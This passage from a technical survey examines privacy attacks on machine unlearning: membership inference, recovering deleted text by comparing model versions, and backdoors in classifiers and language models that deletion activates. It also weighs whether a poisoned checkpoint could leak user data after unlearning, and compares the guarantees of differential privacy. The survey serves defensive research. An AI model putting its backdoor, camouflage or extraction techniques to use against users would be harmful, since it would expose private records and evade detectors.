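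For the random strings, by contrast, the attack was weakest after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth pass it was as accurate as before unlearning began. By then, the model's loss on the strings had risen above what it would have been had the model never seen them, which made them recognizable again. Different records reach that never-seen level at different times, so no single stopping point works for all of them.

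This attacker was unusually well equipped, with 20 other models for comparison and the exact records to test. A real attacker would probably do worse. But weaker tests can understate the risk. After the best unlearning methods, a standard attack on the image classifiers was right less than 55% of the time, while the attack tailored to each image beat guessing by a margin two to three times as large.

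### A population-level test of retained records

LiRA calibrates its test to each record. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* tests whether retained records also become more exposed to a simpler attack that applies one rule to every record. The study trained image classifiers, ran an existing attack called ML-Leaks on them, and compared the share of retained images labelled as members before and after unlearning. This share rose for all five unlearning methods tested. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 79.1% to 88.0% with gradient ascent, and from 81.3% to 84.1% with a method that prunes weights. With full retraining, it rose from 80.3% to either 90.9% or 92.9%; two tables in the paper give different figures.

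The proposed cause is that each training update is a compromise between all the records in the training data. Once the forget set is removed, updates can fit the retained records more closely, so the model's behavior on them differs more from its behavior on records it hasn't trained on. In support of this, the study found that after unlearning, the accuracy gap between retained records and the rest widened, and the model's outputs for the two groups moved further apart.

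There are two reasons for doubt. First, the reported shares cover only retained images, with no matching figure for false alarms. If the attack became more likely to label any image a member, the share would rise without anyone losing privacy. Second, the explanation implies that removing random records and retraining should make the rest easier to identify, yet Carlini and colleagues removed a random tenth of their images and saw almost no change.

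### Comparing two models to find retained records

An attacker who has access to the model before and after a deletion can do better than one who sees only one version. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, use this to find retained records. For an image x with the correct label y, they measure

change = (new model's probability for y) − (old model's probability for y)

A model that has memorized an image stays confident about it after other images are deleted, because the image is still in the training data. Its confidence on an image it never trained on depends on general patterns and changes more when the training data changes. In an invented example, the old model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 for a retained image and 0.97 for an unseen one, so the attacker can hardly tell them apart. If the new model gives 0.98 and 0.80, the probabilities have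 fallen by 0.01 and 0.17, and the attacker can easily tell the images apart.

Xue and colleagues tested the attack on two kinds of image classifier, using the datasets CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They deleted 5% of the training images by retraining without them, then ran the attack on 500 retained images and 500 unseen ones. The table shows the attack's accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

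| Data and classifier | Old model only | New model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| SVHN, ALLCNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

Using both models raised accuracy by 8 to 13 percentage points over the new model alone. The attack was weaker against approximate unlearning, which also disturbs the model's predictions on retained images. It still outperformed the other attacks in the comparison.

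In the two middle columns, an attacker who had only the new model did at most 1.6 points better than one who had only the old model. In the Dual-View experiments, at least, nearly all the extra leakage therefore came from comparing the two models, and very little came from the changed training set. These figures also count mistakes on unseen images, unlike those in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, where the share of retained images labelled as members rose by 10 points or more after retraining. Some of that larger rise may reflect an attack that had become more likely to label any image as a member.

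The deletion itself may not have been necessary. Two separately trained models tend to agree more on records they both trained on than on other records, even without any deletion. The retrained models also differed from the originals more than one would expect. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet18 model's accuracy on unseen images fell from 81.3% to 67.1% after it lost only 5% of its training data. Comparing two models trained on the same full dataset with different random seeds would show how much of the leak retraining alone could cause. If it could cause most of the leak, deletion matters here mainly because it gives the attacker a second model.

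*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* makes a similar comparison and extends it to Pythia, a small language model with 70 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it to rate film-review sentences, deleted 2% of them, and tried to sort sentences into deleted, retained and unseen. Guessing would get a third right. The attack got 73.7% right after retraining and 68.5% after gradient ascent. But this model had badly overfitted, with 99% accuracy on its training sentences and 46% on new ones, and overfitting greatly helps this attack. For image classifiers that overfitted little both before and after unlearning, the attack sorted only 37.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, barely better than chance.

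### Recovering deleted text after exact retraining

A comparison can also reveal what the user deleted. If the old model finds a continuation much more likely than the new one does, that continuation probably came from the forget set. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, a paper first released under the title *Breaking the Gold Standard*, turn this into a way of generating text. At each step, they score every possible next token v as

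score(v) = log p_new(v) + w × (log p_old(v) − log p_new(v))

With w = 1, the new model's terms cancel, so the attacker is using only the old model. A larger w exaggerates the difference between the two models. The researchers set w to 2.0 for one model and 1.4 for another.

The letter to Ms Olsen can serve as an example if, for simplicity, we treat the code 7341 as a single token. After "your new access code is", the old model gives the code a probability of 0.20 and the word "ready" a probability of 0.30. An attacker who has only the old model and picks the most likely token gets "ready". The new model, retrained without the letter, gives the code 0.01 and "ready" 0.32. An attacker with both models can pick the token with the highest score, which for w = 2 is the logarithm of p_old² / p_new. That ratio is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4 for the code and 0.09 / 0.32 ≈ 0.28 for "ready", so the attacker now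 gets the code.

The ratio can also pick out nonsense. A token with a probability of one in a million under the old model and one in ten trillion under the new one would have a ratio of 10 and rank above the code. Wu and colleagues therefore consider only tokens that are reasonably likely under the old model, by default at least one hundred-thousandth as likely as its most likely token. This excludes the nonsense token in the example.

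The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, on news articles, invented author biographies and biology papers. They then deleted 10% of each dataset and fine-tuned each original base model again on the remaining 90%. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage, or the question for the biographies, which were in question-and-answer form. The table gives the share of deleted passages whose remaining text the attacker recovered in full.

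| Data and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News, Llama-2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biographies, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Biographies, Llama-2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers, Llama-2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Exact unlearning worked against attackers who had only the new model, since they recovered almost nothing. Attackers who had also kept the old model recovered more with both than with the old model alone, and more than twice as much in two of the six tests. The gain was smallest for the Llama-2 news model, which had memorized the most to begin with. In a further test on invented medical notes, an attacker who knew details such as a patient's name, birth date and visit date recovered 14% of the notes with the old model and 21% with both.

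This attack was much less effective after approximate unlearning. For Phi-1.5 on the biographies, using both models after exact retraining had raised the share recovered from 7.0% to 12.0%. The share was only 7.3% after plain gradient ascent, and 9.0% after gradient ascent combined with training on retained records. Gradient ascent left the user with a model that worked badly, and the damage was so great that the difference between the two models no longer clearly indicated the deleted text.

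### Recovering deleted text from both sets of weights

Later work reaches almost the opposite conclusion about approximate unlearning. The attack in *TRACE* (2026) needs only the two sets of weights and no opening words. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In many models, an unlearning run changes only the embeddings of the tokens in the text it processes, so an attacker can compare the two embedding tables to get a short list of the words and word pieces in the deleted text.

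The attacker then assembles these tokens into sentences, extending many candidates one token at a time and keeping the best. The score for a candidate text x is

(PPL_new(x) − PPL_old(x)) / PPL_old(x)^A

where PPL is perplexity. The top of the fraction favours text that became harder to predict after unlearning, and the bottom favours text that the old model found fluent. The exponent A grows with the length of x, so that an unusual opening can survive the early steps while a longer candidate has to read like real text.

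The main tests deleted eight short texts at a time. With Llama-2 and gradient ascent, the attack fully recovered 95% of the deleted biographical texts and 94% of the deleted news texts. A version that ranked candidates using only the old model's perplexity recovered 29% and 38%. With 128 texts deleted at once, the full attack still recovered 71% and 74%. A text counted as recovered if it appeared anywhere among the attacker's reconstructions, so these figures don't measure how many false reconstructions the attacker would have to sort through. The models were trained for five passes over their data, and the attack worked less well on models trained for fewer.

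*TRACE* also tests an attacker who can see token probabilities from both models but not their weights. Without the embeddings, this attacker has to search the whole vocabulary. In one set-up with a smaller model, the share of texts fully recovered fell from 76% to 55%.

Exact retraining made the attack in *TRACE* much weaker, although it could still recover a small fraction of the texts. Wu and colleagues, however, found that retraining helped their attacker more than approximate unlearning did. Their attack uses the new model's predictions as a guide, so it works best when the new model is good. The *TRACE* attack gets much of its strength from the traces a narrow edit leaves in the embeddings and from the sharp rise in perplexity on the deleted text. Retraining changes weights throughout the network and hides those traces. Neither way of unlearning is reliably safer if an attacker might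 hold both versions of the model.

### When the attacker still has the old model

A user who deletes records may also take the old model offline. An attacker who arrives later then has nothing to compare with the new model, which reveals little of the deleted text alone, as the table from Wu and colleagues shows. Withdrawing the old model is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't protect against attackers who got what they needed while it was available.

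If the user published the fine-tuned weights, anyone who downloaded them still has the old model. People often keep such copies for further fine-tuning. A service that never published its weights may still keep the old version on its own systems for reversing a bad update or for an audit. *TRACE* lists engineers, platform operators and auditors among those who may have legitimate access to both versions. In federated learning, every participant may receive each new version of the shared model. If an update contains only one participant's deletion, the others can compare the versions before and after it.

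The person who requested the deletion may also be an attacker. Xue and colleagues point out that people reasonably want to check that their data is gone, which means querying the model before and after the deletion. Someone who also queries it about other people's records both times has what the Dual-View attack needs, provided they chose those records in advance and the service returns probabilities as well as answers.

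For membership inference, saved outputs are nearly as good as a saved model. The attacker needs only the probability or loss that the old model gave each candidate record. A malicious publisher who tested a challenge set when the service opened would already have these values. The publisher's copy of the original checkpoint can't replace them, because it predates training on the user's records.

Saved outputs are less useful for recovering deleted text. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have kept the old model's token probabilities from an earlier extraction attempt. But their method uses both models at every step, and the text it builds may soon differ from what the old model produced by itself. The attacker then needs probabilities that nobody saved. In the Olsen example, the saved output might cover what follows "ready" but not what follows 7341. The main attack in *TRACE*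 can't use saved outputs because it needs the old weights.

A user may not be able to hide a deletion by combining it with other changes. When Wu and colleagues added unrelated text during retraining, the attack became only slightly weaker, even with ten times as much added text as deleted text. In *TRACE*, further fine-tuning on up to 500 retained texts after approximate unlearning reduced the amount recovered but didn't stop the attack.

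Taking the old model offline also doesn't protect against the onion effect or the side effects of editing, because in both cases the attacker needs only the new model, which the user has just deployed.

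## Whether a checkpoint can be built so that unlearning sets off the leak

Deleting records from a model can expose data even when the checkpoint is clean. A malicious publisher might try to plan such a leak by building a checkpoint that doesn't leak while the user fine-tunes and tests it, but exposes some records when the user deletes others. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a demonstration of this. Researchers have shown several parts of the attack separately, but mostly with attackers who have powers that a publisher lacks, and often with a different kind of harm.

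Catalogues of attacks on unlearning don't list this attack either. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts published privacy attacks by whose data leaks and what the attacker manipulates. It lists only two attacks on retained records, and both rely on a maliciously chosen forget set. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that use unlearning to activate backdoors, cause errors or leak data, but none involves a leak planted in a downloaded checkpoint.

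These gaps may partly reflect what researchers have looked for. The survey by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, considers attackers who contribute training data, request deletions or query the finished model. In its setting, a company trains its own model on data it has collected, so nobody supplies a base model. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, which measured leaks of retained records, explicitly assumes that the attacker can't poison the training data and then request its removal.

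### Deletion can switch on a dormant backdoor

The clearest evidence that unlearning can activate a hidden backdoor comes from image classifiers. The trigger is a change to a picture, such as a small checkerboard in one corner, that makes the classifier give the label the attacker chose.

*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) considers a company that trains a classifier on its users' pictures and lets them delete their pictures later. The attacker is a user who contributes two kinds of picture and needs no access to the model while preparing the attack. Poisoned pictures contain a trigger and have a wrong label, such as "airplane" on a picture of a dog. Camouflage pictures contain the same trigger and a little random noise, but have the right label. The poisoned pictures teach the model that the trigger means "airplane", but with enough camouflage pictures, the model learns to mostly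 ignore the trigger. After the company has tested and launched the model, the attacker asks the company to delete the camouflage pictures, so that only the poisoned ones remain from the attacker's contribution.

Alam and colleagues tried this on four datasets with four kinds of trigger, using five camouflage pictures for each poisoned one. The table shows how often the model gave triggered pictures the attacker's label, averaged over the triggers.

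| Dataset | Poisoned pictures only | With camouflage, before deletion | After deleting the camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 17.9% | 99.3% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 97.6% | 6.6% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.7% | 9.2% | 93.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 96.0% | 11.6% | 95.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by little more than one percentage point on average. The camouflage also helped the model evade three backdoor detectors. One of them, Neural Cleanse, flags any model that scores 2 or more. For the checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10, the model scored 2.12 with equal numbers of camouflage and poisoned pictures, and 1.77 with three times as many camouflage pictures as poisoned ones. The camouflage didn't fully suppress the backdoor, since the model gave the attacker's label to more than one in six triggered CIFAR-10 pictures even before the deletion.

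The attack can also require many pictures. With the checkerboard trigger, the attacker contributes one poisoned and five camouflage pictures for every 100 clean ones. Another trigger needs ten poisoned pictures per 100 clean ones, and therefore 50 camouflage pictures. That attacker would supply more than a third of the training data and then ask the company to delete most of the pictures they had supplied.

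Alam and colleagues deleted the camouflage by exact retraining. This produces the same kind of model as training without the camouflage from the start, so the backdoor was almost bound to return. The more informative result is how well the camouflage hid the backdoor before it was deleted. The researchers expect approximate unlearning to restore the backdoor too, but did not test it.

*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024), *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* describe other backdoors that deletion activates. In all of these studies, the attacker poisons the training data and chooses what to delete, and the harm is that the model gives a wrong label.

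### Related results on language models and leaks

*All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) showed that a user's later processing of a released language model can activate behaviour that the publisher planted. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes an attack more closely related to unlearning, in which the publisher unlearns some knowledge before release but leaves a hidden trigger that brings it back. The publisher does the unlearning, as in the attack by Rashid and colleagues, and the hidden material isn't the user's private data.

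For the reverse order to work, a model would have to store the user's records in a form that attackers can't extract until the deletion. Memorized data can be in such a state. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) found that private data can become harder to extract while a language model trains on other text, and that further fine-tuning can make it accessible again. The same fine-tuning recovered almost nothing extra from GPT-2 Medium after unlearning with negative preference optimization, which trains a model away from chosen outputs. On the milder of two unlearned versions, recovery was 71.0% before the fine-tuning and 71.3% after.

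*PrivUn* (2026) reports a larger rebound on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After gradient ascent, direct prompts retrieved none of the deleted data, but a fine-tuning attack raised the recovery rate to 26.2%. The two studies used different models, unlearning methods and attacks, so they don't contradict each other. Fine-tuning revived the data in both studies, and neither shows unlearning reviving it.

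There is also a theoretical result about deletions that expose retained records. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, studied systems that respond to each deletion exactly as if they had been retrained from the start. They showed that, for certain tasks, an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire dataset just by requesting deletions, even though the same tasks are secure when nobody deletes anything. The attacker needs to control only a few records. (The required number grows with the dataset, but can grow arbitrarily slowly.)

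Suppose a service publishes a tenth of its records, and which tenth depends on how many entries one contributor has. If nobody deletes anything, the other nine-tenths stay private. If the contributor deletes entries one at a time and the service updates its answer after each, every deletion can reveal another tenth, until everyone else's records are exposed even though the service handled each request correctly. Cohen and colleagues' result applies to specially chosen tasks, and their attacker controls some of the data and the deletions. It doesn't show that fine-tuning a language model is such a task.

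*SoK* (2026) measured privacy leakage after models unlearned data that its owners had perturbed before publication so that models would learn little from it. Unlearning this data may make the original, unperturbed versions easier to identify as members. This is a leak rather than a wrong label, but it affects the data that the user removed, not the retained records. The study compares the unlearned models with retrained ones, so its figures don't show whether leakage was higher after unlearning than before.

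### What a publisher would lack

A contributor who plants camouflage knows which data hides the backdoor and can have that data removed at will. The publisher of a hospital's base model has neither advantage. When a patient asks the hospital to delete a letter, the publisher doesn't choose the letter and probably never hears about the request. A publisher who was also a patient could file a request, but only for their own records.

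Some side effects of deletion are predictable. Li and colleagues showed that making a language model forget certain people or brands can damage its knowledge of others that nobody asked to remove. An attacker could choose which deletion requests to file by studying another model from the same family, which a publisher always has. But the attacker still has to file the requests, and the attack destroys knowledge instead of exposing it.

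Exact retraining creates a more basic obstacle because it is the same as a first fine-tuning on the retained records. The checkpoint could therefore leak after the deletion but not before it only if the deleted records had been suppressing the leak. In *ReVeil*, the attacker supplied pictures for that purpose. Here the user's own records would have to suppress the leak, and the publisher has never seen them. The onion effect shows that one person's record can hide another's, but Carlini and colleagues found almost no change after removing a random tenth of their images.

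Approximate unlearning seems a likelier trigger, because it can change the weights in ways that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. The publisher would still have to guess which method the user will choose, and results on image classifiers suggest that the choice can matter a great deal. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* compared several backdoors on CIFAR-10 under different methods:

| Backdoor | Unlearning method | Attack success before deletion | Attack success after deletion |
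|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own | Retraining | 8.9% | 89.0% |
| The study's own | Gradient ascent | 12.7% | 87.9% |
| UBA-Inf | Retraining | 14.7% | 89.3% |
| UBA-Inf | Gradient ascent | 17.4% | 54.1% |

The study's own backdoor usually still worked when the attacker had prepared for one unlearning method and the victim used another, so a publisher might not need to know the exact method. But retraining raised the share of triggered pictures given the attacker's label to 89.0%, which is hard to explain. If the stated rates refer to the whole training set, the attacker contributed 1,500 camouflage pictures and deleted 250 of them, so retraining should give a model much like one trained with 1,250 from the start. A model trained with 1,000 camouflage pictures gave the attacker's label to only 21.8% of triggered pictures, so the 250 deleted pictures would need to have suppressed the backdoor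 far more than the rest.

The planted property would also have to survive the user's fine-tuning. Data traps and recitation backdoors show that this is possible, but neither has to stay dormant until a deletion. A dormant leak would also have to go undetected in any privacy test the user ran after fine-tuning.

A leak also differs from a wrong label in how much the attacker can teach the model in advance. A model needs only one rule to misclassify pictures, and the attacker can teach it that rule before release. To leak a patient's letter, the model has to reveal text that it was first trained on during fine-tuning and that the publisher has never seen. At most, the publisher could plant a way to extract whatever the model memorizes from the user's data. Zhang and colleagues' recitation backdoor does this, but it is activated by a secret instruction rather than by unlearning.

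Approximate unlearning could therefore conceivably set off a leak, but a leak that depends on exact retraining looks much less likely. There is too little evidence to call either a known attack.

### What later unlearning might do to known leaking checkpoints

It would be easier to test how unlearning affects the leaking checkpoints that researchers have already built. Rashid and colleagues measured leakage after fine-tuning, as did the other groups. Nobody appears to have then unlearned some of the user's records and measured how much the rest leaked.

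Exact retraining would probably make little difference, because the user would start again from the same poisoned checkpoint, which amounts to repeating the published attack with slightly fewer records. Approximate unlearning could weaken the leak, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

Unlearning might instead weaken the leak. *PrivUn* fine-tuned a Llama model on Enron emails and news articles, and found that unlearning some of the data also made the model forget material outside the forget set. If the same happened on a poisoned checkpoint, the retained records might become harder to extract, but the model would also become less accurate.

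Unlearning is a poor way to remove poison. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several practical approximate methods on models trained on poisoned data, and they failed to remove its effects. Those methods were given the poisoned examples to unlearn, whereas a user who deletes ordinary patient letters gives the method no examples of the poison, because the publisher put it directly into the weights.

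Unlearning could also make the leak worse. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, warn that gradient ascent on a text classifier's poisoned examples may shift the trigger's influence to other classes instead of eliminating it. It is unknown whether a leak could similarly shift from deleted records to retained ones.

Unlearning might also cause a leak by making the model memorize the data that is kept. Mamun and colleagues made models memorize a secret by running gradient ascent on near-copies of it while training on the real text. A hospital that runs gradient ascent on one patient's letter while training on similar letters might accidentally make the model memorize the letters it keeps. This could happen on a clean checkpoint too, so testing only a poisoned checkpoint would not show whether the poisoning was to blame.

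### An experiment with four models

Comparing four models would separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of unlearning. A researcher would fine-tune a clean checkpoint and a poisoned one on the same private records, then apply unlearning to a copy of each. The researcher would then run the same privacy attack on all four models to measure how much each leaks about the retained records.

| | Without unlearning | With unlearning |
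|---|---|---|
| Clean checkpoint | C₀ | C₁ |
| Poisoned checkpoint | P₀ | P₁ |

C₁ − C₀ is the change that unlearning causes on a clean checkpoint, and P₁ − P₀ is the change on the poisoned one. Amplification is the difference between these changes:

amplification = (P₁ − P₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

If it is positive, unlearning increases leakage more (or reduces it less) on the poisoned checkpoint than on the clean one. The next table shows three possible outcomes, using invented numbers. Leakage is measured as TPR at 1% FPR on retained records.

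| Invented outcome | C₀ | C₁ | P₀ | P₁ | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning sets off a hidden leak | 10% | 13% | 12% | 40% | 25 points |
| Unlearning leaves the poisoning's effect unchanged | 10% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 0 points |
| Unlearning weakens the poisoning | 10% | 13% | 40% | 30% | −13 points |

For the hidden leak, the calculation is (40 − 12) − (13 − 10) = 25. In the middle row, the poisoned model leaks 30 points more than the clean one both before and after unlearning. A researcher who measured the two models only after unlearning would wrongly attribute that gap to unlearning.

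Demonstrating the reverse order requires both amplification and a checkpoint that leaks little before unlearning. P₀ should be close to C₀, as it is in the first row (12% and 10%). If P₀ were 40% and P₁ were 68%, the amplification would still be 25 points, but an ordinary privacy test could have caught the leak before unlearning.

The comparison needs many records because it combines four uncertain measurements. If the members are 500 retained records and the four measurements are treated as independent, sampling error alone gives the amplification in the first row a standard error of about 3.3 points. A result of 25 points would stand out clearly, but one of 5 points could easily be chance. Differences between training runs would add to the uncertainty, so the researcher should repeat the whole experiment several times with different random seeds.

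The models without unlearning also need a comparable amount of training. If the unlearned models receive 200 extra updates and the others none, any difference might come from the extra training. For approximate unlearning, the comparison models should get the same number of ordinary updates. For exact retraining, the researcher should retrain them on the full dataset with a new random seed. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* used a related control, deleting equal numbers of clean pictures to check whether the backdoor appeared merely because unlearning had damaged the model.

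To match a publisher's real position, a test should have someone else choose the forget set and the unlearning method after the checkpoint is final. The privacy attack should use only the current model, because Xue and colleagues found that seeing the model both before and after unlearning helps an attacker even when the checkpoint is clean.

The scale of measurement can affect the answer too. If unlearning doubled leakage on both checkpoints, from 10% to 20% on one and from 30% to 60% on the other, amplification would be 20 points even though the proportional increase was the same. Some checkpoints also leak so much already that unlearning can add very little. PreCurious, for example, identified nearly all the members on Penn Treebank before any unlearning. Researchers should therefore publish all four leakage figures along with the amplification.

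The experiment could begin by applying unlearning to the leaking checkpoints that researchers have already built. If the leak clearly grew, that would show that a user's deletions can make an existing attack worse. If it didn't grow, it might still do so in a checkpoint designed to respond to unlearning, since nobody built the existing ones for that purpose.

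## What unlearning and differential privacy guarantee on an untrusted checkpoint

Experiments measure how much data particular attacks expose, while a mathematical guarantee can also cover attacks nobody has tried. Unlearning and differential privacy both offer such guarantees, but an unlearning guarantee takes the starting checkpoint as given. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about the user's records even if the publisher has poisoned the checkpoint.

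### Unlearning is measured against retraining from the same checkpoint

Suppose a user fine-tunes a checkpoint c on private records D and later deletes a forget set F. Because training is random, exact unlearning must produce each possible model with the same probability as

Train(c, D without F)

Certified unlearning allows a small difference, set by two numbers, ε and δ. In the form given in *SoK*, two conditions must hold for every set S of possible models:

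Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

Pr[retrained model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in S] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning.

Published definitions usually leave out c and treat the starting weights as part of the training algorithm. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), for example, retraining draws its starting weights from the same distribution as the original training. A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model starts from the downloaded checkpoint. If the publisher poisoned it, perfect unlearning produces a model trained from poisoned weights on the retained records.

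The invented losses from the earlier example of two patient letters illustrate this. The hospital fine-tunes on letters to Ms Olsen and Ms Berg, and Ms Olsen then asks it to delete hers.

| Letter | Poisoned checkpoint, before deletion | Poisoned checkpoint, after exact unlearning | Clean checkpoint, after exact unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Olsen's (deleted) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Ms Berg's (retained) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

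An attacker who treats any loss below 1.8 as a sign of membership identifies both letters before the deletion and only Ms Berg's afterwards. The hospital has kept its promise to Ms Olsen, but Ms Berg is as exposed as before. The guarantee still holds, because retraining from the same checkpoint would also give her letter a loss of 1.3. The harm is visible only in a comparison with the clean checkpoint, which the definition of unlearning doesn't require.

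A certificate can imply that the leak survives. Suppose an attacker identifies Ms Berg's letter 60% of the time on models retrained from the poisoned checkpoint. If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, the two conditions keep the attacker's success rate on the unlearned model between 54% and 66%. A stricter certificate would keep it closer to 60%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover private data already in the checkpoint when the user downloaded it. For example, a publisher using Wen and colleagues' method might have made the model memorize Ms Olsen's letter. The hospital can remove the letter from D but not from c, and retraining may leave traces of it.

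Some certified unlearning methods have guarantees that hold for any starting weights. Noisy fine-tuning, for example, trains on the retained records while adding random noise, and must give nearly the same distribution of results from any two starting points. Taken literally, this would remove the poisoning too. But *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) shows that such a method can't both guarantee good performance and be faster than retraining from scratch, because it would have to work just as well from random weights. On a downloaded language model, it would also erase the pretraining that the user downloaded the model for.

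Plain gradient ascent has no such certificate. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that methods using only the forget set can't match retraining in general, because their results depend on the model's earlier training. The publisher's poisoning is part of that training, so a method that worked well on a clean checkpoint may behave differently on a poisoned one.

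### Differential privacy holds for any starting weights

Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, achieves this by changing each training step:

1. It picks each record for the batch at random, with a small fixed probability.
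2. It computes a separate gradient for each chosen record and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C.
3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the weights.

The privacy proof for DP-SGD doesn't depend on the checkpoint's weights. A publisher can design a checkpoint on which one record produces a very large gradient, but DP-SGD shrinks that gradient to length C before adding noise. The guarantee therefore holds for any checkpoint that the publisher fixed without using the private records. It covers every record in the fine-tuning data, whether or not anyone later asks to delete it.

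Private fine-tuning won't necessarily remove a user's records from a checkpoint if the publisher already had them and put them there. The guarantee also holds only if the user's software carries out the algorithm faithfully. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack in which custom code shipped with a model searches the user's data during fine-tuning for secrets, such as passwords for online services. Repetition weakens the guarantee too. If a letter appears ten times in the data, an epsilon of 1 per copy gives the letter only the protection of an epsilon of 10.

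The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the models on which an attacker would call a certain record a member. The probability of ending up in S is the true-positive rate if the record was in the data, and the false-positive rate if it wasn't. So

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) states this bound, which applies to every attack on the trained model, including attacks by the publisher. The next table gives the limits when δ is close to zero. The last column assumes that the attacker thought the record had a 1% chance of being a member before the attack flagged it.

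| Epsilon | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest chance of membership after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit | 97% |
| 10 | No useful limit | No useful limit | Over 99% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the formula stops limiting the attacker once epsilon passes about 4.6, because e^4.6 is roughly 100.

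Each new release of a model can weaken the protection. If a hospital fine-tunes with an epsilon of 1 and then retrains three times after deletions, each time with an epsilon of 1, the retained letters have contributed to four models. For an attacker who sees all four, the epsilons can add up to 4, which raises the limit at a 1% false-positive rate from 2.7% to 54.6%.

Differential privacy can also protect a deleted record from someone who compares the models before and after its deletion. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated such attacks on several kinds of model and showed that differential privacy with a small enough epsilon prevents them.

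### Why weak attacks are a poor reason to choose a loose epsilon

Developers often choose an epsilon so large that differential privacy guarantees almost nothing. Feng and Tramèr cite a production system with an epsilon above 8. Developers accept such values because the attacks they know of are much less successful than the guarantee allows. Rashid and colleagues' attack, for example, identified very few members with confidence at an epsilon of 10.

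This habit has some theoretical support. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows a pool of candidate records, a random half of which are in the training data. The attacker doesn't know which other records are in the data, which makes the effect of any one record harder to isolate. The paper proves that under some procedures this attacker is right at most two-thirds of the time, even though those procedures don't satisfy pure differential privacy (δ = 0) for any finite epsilon.

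A malicious publisher can remove much of this uncertainty by giving the target record its own place in the network. Feng and Tramèr did this with the kind of unit described earlier, which only one chosen record activates. When DP-SGD shrinks that record's gradient, nearly all of what remains falls on the weights connected to this unit, while the other records have no gradient there. After T training steps, the total change in those weights is

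noise, if the record was not in the data

C × (number of times the record was in a batch) + noise, if it was

The noise has a standard deviation of σC√T, where σ is the noise multiplier, which the user chooses. The attacker can estimate the change by querying the model, without seeing the final weights.

Feng and Tramèr applied this to a small image classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with a noise multiplier of 1 and a δ of 0.00001. They calculated the attack's success from the two distributions above instead of running the attack thousands of times. The table shows the results for training only the final layer, and the figures in its last column follow from their formula and settings.

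| Epsilon guaranteed by the proof | Passes over the data | Epsilon reached by the attack | Members found at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 27 | 2.2 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 69 | 3.6 | 6.8% |
| 8 | 156 | 5.8 | 14% |

The attack reached 64% to 73% of the guaranteed epsilon. These figures assume that the whole gradient falls on the chosen weights. Feng and Tramèr measured at least 97%, which would make the attack slightly weaker. Users who don't trust the publisher therefore can't assume that an epsilon of 8 protects data as well as an epsilon of 1. If they choose epsilon by testing known attacks on a clean checkpoint, they may badly underestimate the risk.

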